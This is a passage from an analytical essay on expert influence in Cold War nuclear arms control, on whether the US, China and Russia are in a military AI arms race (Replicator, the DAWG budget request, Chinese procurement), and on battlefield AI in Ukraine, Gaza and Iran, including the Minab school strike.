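The publisher of Evangelista's book acknowledges a widespread belief that the activists' influence was negligible and that the Reagan administration alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. Abrams (2001), in *Unarmed Forces*, a review of the book, calls the idea that American spending forced Moscow to give way "conservative mythology" and thinks Evangelista makes a strong case. But Abrams had helped lead one of the groups in the book, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran are also describing their own achievements. Soviet records would be a better source, but Evangelista told an interviewer that the archives held less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

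One objection is that leaders consult experts to justify what they already want. Gorbachev wanted to end the nuclear arms race before American seismologists went to Kazakhstan, and Velikhov was already in his circle. Haas himself describes leaders using experts this way, and adds that politicians can blame the experts if the policy fails. He also reports that studies of science and American policy had found scientists' influence to be slight and passing at best.

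A second objection is that the American and Soviet governments accepted limits only once both feared the cost of racing. The dates give this some support. Soviet scientists heard the argument against missile defences in 1964, but nothing happened for years. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate voted to fund the American shield, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits. Moscow now faced the prospect of an expensive competition with a country that had better electronics. On this reading, the shield did more to bring about the treaty than the physicists who opposed it, as people who want to negotiate from strength would expect.

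The 1972 agreement did not restrict missiles with several warheads, and this is the hardest case for believers in expert influence. Some of the American scientists who opposed missile defences also warned against these missiles, with the same access and much the same arguments, but expert agreement on the danger was clearly not enough to secure limits.

Later cooperation had mixed results too. In 1991 Thomas Neff, an American physicist, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that Moscow dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Over two decades Russia diluted and sold 500 tons, from about 20,000 warheads, for roughly $17 billion. But *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American and Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s, finds that many promising initiatives eventually faltered, and that people often blame high-level politics and changing national interests.

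Supporters have a good answer to the argument from cost. Cost can explain why the two governments wanted to save money, but not which weapons they would give up. Kosygin knew in 1967 that defences were expensive, yet he still thought they were the harmless part of the arsenal. Somebody had to persuade the Soviet leadership to limit defences first. Even if the two sides simply gave up the weapons that worked worst, as a sceptic could say, their leaders depended on physicists to tell them which weapons those were.

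Haas replies to the other objection by arguing that experts whom a leader brings in for show may push the policy further than the leader intended. Velikhov's answer to Gorbachev fits this well. Gorbachev wanted to stop testing, but Velikhov and Cochran put that wish into practice before the Politburo could prevent it.

The Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, even though the 1972 treaty had nearly abolished missile defences. This counts against the theory behind the treaty, which was that defences cause missile build-ups. The stockpile might have grown faster if the Americans had built a large shield, but there is no way to test that. The two governments acted on a belief that was partly right at best, which is consistent with Haas's warning that a consensus can be wrong.

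The evidence for expert influence is strongest on what the limits covered and how soon they came, and weakest on whether leaders wanted limits at all. In the successful cases, someone in power already wanted a way out or was at least unsure about continuing, and experts supplied a proposal the other side could accept. Their role was smaller than the most enthusiastic accounts suggest, but without it the wish for restraint might not have led to any limits.

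### From missiles to military AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, draws three lessons for military AI from the history of nuclear weapons. He argues that norms can slow the spread of a weapon to more countries, that organised epistemic communities can "effectively catalyze arms control", and that accidents will remain likely in many military uses of AI, whatever governments promise about human control.

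"Catalyze" is the right word, because experts can speed up restraint that is already possible but can't force it on governments. To become an "organized" community in Haas's sense, the thousands of worried researchers who sign a letter would also have to agree on how military AI leads to disaster, settle on limits, and present those limits to officials.

This position appeals to people who find the other remedies unconvincing. A treaty on autonomous weapons needs someone to define what it covers, and better testing at home does not ease a rival's fears. Experts working across borders could help with both problems. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) calls for a "global epistemic community" to shape the technology together with governments, AI firms and security experts.

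The comparison with physicists is weak partly because, as McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes. Physicists on government salaries also faced pressure, but they had no financial stake in the weapons. Money could distort what AI experts say about safety, or make officials suspect that it has.

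The other weakness is that the argument for restraint is harder to check for military AI than it was for missile defences. The case against missile defences was short, and a sceptic in Moscow could test it with simple calculations. The nearest equivalents for military AI are claims about how two sides' software would interact in a crisis, or how much testing a frightened government would skip. These claims may well be true, but they depend on how secret programs behave in situations that nobody has seen, so a Chinese general has much less reason to accept an American's calculation.

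Rivalry between governments can also limit the influence of an expert community that does form. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish concludes that the movement acquired many features of an epistemic community but that great-power competition limited its impact. The Cold War physicists faced a rivalry at least as bitter, which raises the question of what helped them overcome it.

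### Conditions for expert influence

Haas's theory and the nuclear cases together suggest six conditions. None guarantees a treaty. The American scientists of the 1960s met the fifth only in part, since many also worked for the Pentagon. An outsider can look for the first five, which concern people and institutions. The sixth is harder to observe because it concerns what leaders think, though budgets and speeches give some clues.

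1. **Specialists in the rival countries agree on how the danger arises.** They give the same account of cause and effect, and they accept the same kinds of evidence for it.
2. **They have a specific limit to propose.** Negotiators could write it down, and the specialists can explain how each side would check it, as the seismologists could for nuclear tests.
3. **They meet often, and keep meeting when relations are bad.** Velikhov had been visiting Princeton for years as a fusion physicist before he needed American help with arms control.
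4. **Some of them can reach the people who decide, in every capital concerned.** By 1967 the Americans had persuaded their own defense secretary, but there was no treaty until Moscow changed its mind as well.
5. **They can afford to give unwelcome advice.** Their salaries, contracts and security clearances do not depend on the answer.
6. **Leaders doubt that more weapons will make them safer.** The doubt may come from a shock, from the cost, or from a rival that has caught up.

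## Are states arming in response to one another?

Scharre rejected the term "arms race" partly because the United States was spending so little on military AI, but its budgets have changed since. If the great powers are racing now, their spending should be rising unusually fast, their officials should be citing rivals' programmes to justify their own, and one side's increases should follow the other's. The timing of the increases matters most, because officials who want money will cite a frightening rival whatever their real motive, and spending can rise in two countries for unrelated reasons.

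The evidence is lopsided, because the United States publishes far more about its programmes than China or Russia does.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of unmanned systems within two years. The Pentagon called them "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Hicks said they would help overcome the Chinese military's advantage in mass, which meant "more ships, more missiles, more forces". According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), they were also meant to cost China money, since shooting one down might take a missile worth far more than the drone.

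Replicator is a clear case of a programme justified by a rival's forces. But Hicks was responding to China's ships and missiles, not Chinese drones or AI, so the programme is better evidence of a general military rivalry than of a race in military AI. Pentagon officials also said they were drawing on the war in Ukraine, where the Ukrainian army was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against a larger Russian force.

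Some of the weapons chosen for Replicator suit Ukraine better than the Pacific. One is the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone with a range of about 40 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Troops already on Taiwan could use the drone against a landing, but the Congressional Research Service lists range among the open questions about Replicator.

Replicator's small budget and limited output suggest that fear of China was at most a weak motive for the programme. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes in fiscal 2023, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. By the summer of 2025 it had fielded hundreds of systems instead of thousands, according to a former defence official. An opinion article, Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, attributes the shortfall to drones that were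 unfinished or too expensive, a lack of software that could command large mixed swarms, and the lack of a regular budget line.

In late 2025 the Pentagon split up the programme. A task force took over its work on defending against small drones, and the rest went to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and buys unmanned systems.

### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, about 242 times the previous year's $225.9 million. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The request also exceeds the $52.8 billion that the White House requested for the entire Marine Corps.

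DAWG's funding is still less than 4% of the $1.5 trillion defence request. The 15% share given in some reports probably comes from confusing the whole request with a separate $350 billion package within it. DAWG's funding is about 15% of that package, and The Cipher Brief uses the figure in that sense.

The comparison with the previous year also exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, including procurement, maintenance, training and supplies. Other budgets presumably covered some of that work before. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend most of the money. Spread evenly over five years, the money would come to just under $11 billion a year, which is still nearly 50 times DAWG's 2026 budget.

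This budget would pay for airframes, engines, spare parts and instructors as well as software, and the Pentagon has published no breakdown, so the total is not a measure of AI spending. Bloomberg Government counts $75 billion for drones and defences against them, including DAWG's share, so much of the counter-drone money seems to be outside DAWG. DefenseScoop reports a different total of $58.5 billion for AI and for the Pentagon's project to link its sensors and commanders. Scharre's figure of $5 billion for 2020 covered only AI-related research and development, so comparing it with the $58.5 billion does not establish a twelvefold rise in AI spending, though a substantial rise seems very likely.

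### What Congress did with it

Only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was in the $350 billion package, which the White House wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the Pentagon used reconciliation for fast-changing technology because it gives more flexibility about when to spend, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Hurst also said the package was for one-time increases, and one would not expect a single large purchase from a government preparing for a long arms race.

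By September the package looked unlikely to pass. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, warned that his programme would lose momentum without "something" from it (*‘Truly concerns me’*, Breaking Defense, 2026). On 12 November Trump told Senate Republicans to pass the $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. But the biggest obstacles had been in his own party, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). House Republicans had planned only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate did not vote on any version before the midterm elections. A week after Trump's appeal, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (*Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, Newsroom America, 2026).

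Meanwhile, the two committees that write the regular defence budget have put much smaller sums into their bills.

| | Money for DAWG | Multiple of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | 1 |
| White House request for 2027 | $54.6 billion | 242 |
| House committee's bill | $1 billion | 4 |
| Senate committee's bill | $3 billion, or $4 billion if this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request | 13 to 18 |

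Neither figure is final. Even the lower one would mean fast growth for a Pentagon office, but DAWG would remain a small part of the budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems together, about 0.6% of a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion. The same bill adds 25 F-35 fighters for $4.1 billion. Senators who believed the country was losing a race in autonomous weapons would probably have divided the money differently.

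Wallace's 10% threshold also applies to total spending. The White House request was 42% above the 2026 total, which implies that the 2026 total was about $1.06 trillion. On that basis the Senate bill would bring growth of only about 4%, before inflation. But Congress had given the Pentagon just over $150 billion in one-off money in 2025, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 NDAA Highlights*. If all of that is in the 2026 total, the regular budget would grow by around 20%. (These totals don't cover exactly the same accounts, so both percentages are rough.)

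American military spending may therefore be growing at the pace of an arms race, depending on how one treats the one-off money, but that pace doesn't show that the United States is responding to a rival. The Senate bill has $47.2 billion for additional munitions, and the war with Iran had left American stocks short. Replenishing stocks after a war is different from matching a rival's build-up, although the Pentagon no doubt considers China when it decides how large those stocks should be.

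The total also would not show a shift from other weapons to autonomous ones. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, the department would have to decide how many of its "exquisite" weapons to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

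### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 without waiting for the funding. The command is meant to put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, and each service will set up a component of it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

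Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command in initial operation by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs a law, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass one. The start-up money was supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

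The command is some of the best evidence that the United States is reacting to other countries' forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar one in June. Congressional officials said the idea came partly from the unmanned forces that Ukraine set up in 2024 and Russia in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. But Ukraine set up its force first, and the United States has armed Ukraine and does not see its drones as a threat, so copying its idea is not part of an arms race.

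Marks cited a rival more directly when he testified to the Senate in March. His main example in *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026) was Rubicon, a well-funded Russian unit that buys its own drones, trains operators and develops tactics outside the usual chain of command. He said Russia was using drones to hunt artillery and supply hubs behind the front, and that the decisive advantage came from organising forces to use the technology well. He did not mention China, which had been Hicks's main reason for Replicator.

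Some of the demand has nothing to do with either country. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, is setting up its own autonomous warfare command. A spokesperson told Task & Purpose that DAWG's resources would help it with priorities such as "countering narcoterrorism".

### What China is buying

China publishes no budget for military AI, so researchers have tried to reconstruct one from procurement notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined some 66,000 notices from April to November 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. The Chinese military seemed most interested in software for analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures, waging information warfare, and guiding autonomous vehicles. The report estimated that the military was spending more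 than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about 0.9% of China's announced defence budget, close to the American share of 0.7% that Scharre cites for the same year.

A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, or 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in 2020 in the earlier study. The two studies searched different records in different ways, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and both count a contract for a few cameras the same as one for a fleet of drones. They also miss China's secret purchases, which probably include its most advanced weapons. The counts make it likely that Chinese purchases have grown, but they don't show how fast or why.

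China also displayed pilotless combat aircraft, large robot submarines and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade does not prove that the navy has a working fleet of these submarines. The submarines were probably not a reply to Replicator, which Hicks had announced two years earlier, because a large submarine usually takes longer than that to design and build.

Individual designs offer better evidence of a reaction. The FH-97, a Chinese drone meant to accompany crewed fighters, appeared at an air show in 2021 and closely resembled the American XQ-58, which first flew in 2019. But copying a design may not be a response to a rival's arming, since armies copy what works from both enemies and friends. The Pentagon, for example, modelled its LUCAS attack drone on Iran's Shahed-136.

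China's total defence spending, by contrast, suggests a government following a long-term plan rather than reacting to each move by its rival. The announced budget grew steadily, by between 6.6% and 8.1% every year from 2016 to 2025, and no American programme seems to have affected that growth. The increases are above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. But the announced figure is incomplete. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40% to 90% more than it announces. A surge in military AI spending could be in the unannounced part, or could have displaced other spending within a steady total.

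### Russia and Ukraine

Russian military spending rose by 38% in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The increase, which was due to the invasion of Ukraine, is well above Wallace's threshold. Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but nobody outside Russia can check that number. Most are small drones that a pilot steers, so even an accurate count would be a poor measure of autonomy.

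The unmanned forces that Belousov proposed were in place by November 2025, according to Russian officials. Russia had an obvious military reason to follow Ukraine's example, and each army has to counter the other's jamming, interceptors and new types of drone within months. The war is the clearest case of two states building unmanned weapons in response to each other, but wartime production is not good evidence of a peacetime race between Russia and the United States or China.

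Russia built up its unmanned forces to fight Ukraine, but the buildup could still start an arms race. Marks then cited those forces as a reason for the United States to do more. In Jervis's security dilemma, a state can frighten a country it is not arming against.

### Explanations other than a race

**Armies are learning from current wars.** American officials' statements support this explanation more than any other. Pentagon officials cited Ukraine when they started Replicator, and Hegseth cited it when he announced the new command. Marks told a conference in September that adversaries "can take a $100,000 drone" and attack a $2 billion ship. The Iran war probably helped officials argue for the DAWG request more than it shaped the request, because the war began less than eight weeks before the request came out and Pentagon budgets usually take more than a year to prepare. Learning and rivalry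 are also hard to separate, because a general who concludes from Ukraine that cheap drones can stop an army will still have a particular rival's army in mind.

**Civilian technology has become cheaper.** Small cameras, batteries and processors now cost so little that a military drone can be nearly disposable. If the price falls from $10,000 to $1,000, an army can buy ten times as many drones without spending more, so a count of its drones would show a large build-up but its budget would not. Cheap parts therefore explain the number of drones better than they explain a request for $54.6 billion. They also explain why countries with no great-power rival are buying drones.

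**Companies want the business.** Anduril, a defence technology company, made several of the drones the Pentagon chose for Replicator. Vincent reports that its co-founder, Palmer Luckey, was a special guest at Hegseth's speech in September, where Hegseth named him, Elon Musk and the politician Newt Gingrich as co-directors of a new project on the future of warfare. DAWG's plan includes keeping production lines open after the first large orders, which manufacturers will welcome.

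These connections show that companies have access, but they do not establish influence, and not all of the industry is pushing for autonomy. The companies that make crewed aircraft and warships also have factories and lobbyists, and Congress has so far treated the F-35 much more favorably than DAWG. If industry influence explains American military spending, it may also explain why so little of that spending has gone to autonomy.

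These explanations are compatible with one another and with an arms race. On the public evidence, the American build-up looks mostly like an attempt to catch up with how others are already fighting, with China as the main long-term reason for hurrying. China appears to be following a plan that predates the recent American programmes. The public evidence does not show that either country changes its pace when the other does, which is the effect Richardson's k is supposed to measure.

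### Data that would tell them apart

The most useful data would be yearly spending on autonomous weapons and military AI in both countries, counted the same way for ten years or more, because otherwise a change in bookkeeping could be mistaken for an arms race. This data doesn't exist yet even for the United States, since DAWG's request combined costs that used to be spread across the department.

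Countries without a great-power rival, such as Brazil, could serve as a comparison. Suppose Brazil, the United States and China all tripled the share of their defence budgets spent on drones. Cheap parts and the lessons of Ukraine would be enough to explain all three increases. If Brazil's share tripled but the American and Chinese shares rose tenfold, rivalry would become a much better explanation for the difference.

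The timing of spending could also help show whether states are responding to one another, if researchers separated news that reaches everyone from news about one rival. Every army saw what drones did in Ukraine, so a worldwide rise in spending afterwards isn't evidence either way. If American spending jumped after each disclosure about a Chinese programme, and Chinese spending after each American one, that would be much stronger evidence of a race. The choice of weapons could help too. Buying drones with the range to cross the Pacific's distances suggests that a state has China in mind, while buying short-range ones suggests that it is responding to the war in Ukraine.

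Congress may soon cut the $54.6 billion the White House requested for DAWG to a few billion, which would test whether China has been building mainly because the United States builds. If it has, Chinese programmes should slow over the following years, but if China arms for its own reasons, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, they should continue as before. The result would be hard to interpret, because outsiders would struggle to see a Chinese slowdown and Chinese planners may already have reacted to the White House's request.

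## How much military advantage do AI and autonomy give, and to whom?

Racing for military AI makes sense only if the technology adds a lot to a country's strength and rivals can't copy it within months. In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, armed forces have used AI and autonomy to make large gains at particular tasks, above all finding targets and hitting them despite radio jamming. It is much less clear that these gains win wars, or that the first to make them can keep the advantage.

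### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that its enemy moves every night. The army's satellites, reconnaissance drones and radio receivers collect far more data than its analysts can examine, so the launcher may well appear in an image that nobody has opened.

Machine learning helps first with detection. One program marks objects in images that resemble launchers, while another transcribes intercepted conversations so that analysts can search them. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that AI replaces 99% of the human labour in analysing sound and text. The programs can be less accurate than people. In 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, identified objects correctly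 about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI models have improved a great deal since, but even the older ones were useful because they could process all the material collected.

A decision-support system then combines the detection with other data, such as maps, lists of known enemy sites and the positions of friendly aircraft. Maven can suggest targets, rank them and propose the munitions and fuel for each strike. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. The quality of its proposals is limited by the quality of the lists it uses, many of which people maintain by hand.

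Next, an officer approves or rejects the proposal. Faster software does not speed up this step, and it can leave officers less time for each proposal. If a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten officers on eight-hour shifts check them, each target gets less than five minutes. Giving every target an hour would take 125 officers.

Autonomy matters most in the strike itself. Defenders may be jamming satellite navigation, so a long-range drone needs another way to find its position. Ukraine's defence ministry describes one such method in *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). The drone's camera picks out roads, rivers and terrain, and software matches them to satellite images its operators loaded before take-off. Near the target, the software looks for military equipment in the live video and steers the drone into it.

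### The last kilometre in Ukraine

The most common attack drone at the front is a small quadcopter whose pilot steers by live video. A portable jammer can cut the video and control signals within 200 to 300 metres of the vehicle it protects, where the pilot most needs them. The signals can also be lost if the drone drops behind a hill.

AI guidance counters jamming by making the radio link unnecessary in the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and from then on one program tracks the truck while another flies the drone. Because the pilot still chooses the target, a drone with this guidance is not an autonomous weapon. CSIS found that such systems lock on from about 1 kilometre away in combat, well outside the jammer's range. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module with the camera, chip and software for $50 to $100.

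According to CSIS, the guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80% and cuts the number a unit needs per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules. Nobody seems to have published a trial that sent guided and unguided drones against similar targets.

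The size of the gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that ordinary missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. The table uses the midpoint of each range and illustrative prices of $400 for a drone and $100 for a module.

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | 12.5% | 8 | $3,200 |
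| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| AI guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $667 |

On these assumptions, guidance cuts the cost of a hit by almost four-fifths for an ordinary pilot, but only by a third for an excellent one. It largely substitutes for skill, and soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, which makes it valuable to an army that loses pilots faster than it can train them. The guidance will usually get a drone to a tank, but not reliably to the thin armour where a good pilot would aim, so a hit does not always destroy the tank.

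In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it ordered that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the armed forces wanted guidance on half of their 2025 purchases, or about a million drones, and calculated that this would increase their killing power twelvefold. The twelvefold figure looks far too high, because if half the drones become three or four times as likely to hit and the other half stay the same, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

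The technology has spread quickly since. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank and said his unit could not have hit it without the extra guidance. In 2026 AI guidance reached larger drones that attack supply lines. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of one of these, the American-made Hornet, in about three months, according to a defence source in Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and most of its strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes a Russian Telegram channel that puts its success rate above 80%. The channel may want to alarm Russian commanders into improving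 their defences, though it otherwise has little reason to overstate an enemy weapon's success.

A few weapons may go further and choose their own targets. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an opinion column, cites New York Times evidence that a self-directed Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, apparently during a test. Such weapons were not yet widely used in November, according to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026).

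Swarms have developed more slowly. In a true swarm, the drones share sensor data, divide up the targets and adjust when some of them are lost, without a pilot for each one. CSIS found only small experiments in early 2025. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered every machine by remote control. Jamming is part of the difficulty, because the drones in a swarm have to stay in contact with each other, while a single drone can fly the last kilometre without a radio link.

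### Gaza and Iran

Israel's armed forces have shown that software can help produce targets much faster. Aviv Kochavi, their former chief of staff, said in 2023 that they used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. The software doesn't account for the whole difference, because an army looks much harder for targets during a war than before one.

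Israel also used a system called Lavender in the war that began in October 2023. According to a +972 Magazine investigation summarised in the same opinion column, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked some 37,000 people as suspects. A check of a random sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

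The United States used decision support on a larger scale against Iran in 2026. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day and that American forces hit over 3,000 in the first days. Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role vary, but The New York Times (2026) reports that it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

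These numbers show how fast the Americans could work. They don't show how many of the targets mattered, or how well anyone checked them.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had just told parents it was closing because of the war, and many had not yet arrived to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children, none older than 13. At least 95 others were wounded. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, a figure that still circulates, but the Minab prosecutor revised the count to 156 in April.

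The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that a preliminary American military inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike. The school building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school later had its own entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the target to Central Command, which was running the war.

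One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The New York Times found that the images used were seven years old. If so, they were taken after the wall went up, so old photographs alone can't explain the mistake.

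There were later chances to catch it too. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An official quoted by Egypt Independent described failures that went back years, with several layers of potential missteps.

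Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound next door. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The attackers may have mistaken the school for something else, but that would not settle whether the strike was lawful, because armed forces must take feasible precautions to check their targets.

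Old data in the official target database is therefore a well-supported cause, though the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed it. Maven's role is less certain. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, but officials told The New York Times in March that human error was more likely, and Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts.

By October, people involved in the internal review had told Bloomberg that the software mattered more, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard site. Bloomberg reported that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and its sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out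 the strike. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) similarly says the "likely cause" was that Maven processed stale data and people deferred to the result. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had still not published its findings, so there was no official account of how much Maven contributed. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that day that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the final decision.

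Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. That is a good argument for using software to check targets, but according to Bloomberg, Maven repeated the error instead of catching it. If software speeds up strikes without improving the checks, errors in the data will lead to more mistaken strikes. If one entry in a hundred is out of date, an air force that hits 50 targets will probably hit at most one wrong target, while an air force that hits 3,000 should expect to hit about 30.

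### Do better attacks win wars?

Some scholars doubt that drones have changed much beyond tactics. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones had supposedly proved decisive. They found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces to be effective. In their view, air warfare is still a contest between hiding and finding, in which the less skilled side suffers more.

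The political scientist Stephen Biddle reached a similar conclusion about Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). Both armies had drones throughout, yet Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv in 2022 but not in the south in 2023. Biddle attributes the difference mainly to how well the defenders had dug in and whether they had reserves. If drones decided battles, armies with similar drones should get more similar results.

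One objection to these studies is that they describe an earlier kind of drone. Jamming was one of the main defences against it, and AI guidance weakens that defence. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, describes a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025, disillusioned by how easily the Russians jammed its drones. Axe argues that AI has since largely solved the problem. From the spring of 2026, AI-guided drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, and he thinks this may prove decisive. Without new supplies of fuel and shells, an army can't attack for long, however well it digs in.

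Weapons can also affect the outcome of a war by preventing a defeat. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and might have lost much more ground without its drones. This is plausible but hard to test, because Ukraine also received Western artillery, intelligence and money.

The sceptics can answer that armies adapt. Russian units can hang nets over roads, spread out their convoys and shoot drones down, and CSIS notes that developers must keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. Hitting many targets also does not necessarily win a war. American forces hit thousands in the first days of the war with Iran, and more than nine months later the two countries were still exchanging strikes. So far, the sceptics are right that AI has not decided a war. They have less reason to be confident about the next few years, since Ukraine's campaign of guided-drone strikes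 on Russian supply lines is less than a year old.

The effect of drones on an arms race also depends on whether they help the attacker or the defender. In Ukraine they have favoured the defence by making it dangerous to gather troops and vehicles for an assault. If that lasts, the security dilemma should be milder than Altmann and Sauer feared when they expected swarms to favour the attacker. The opening of the Iran war suggests an advantage for the attacker, because the side that struck first could work through a target list it had spent years preparing.

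### Who keeps the advantage

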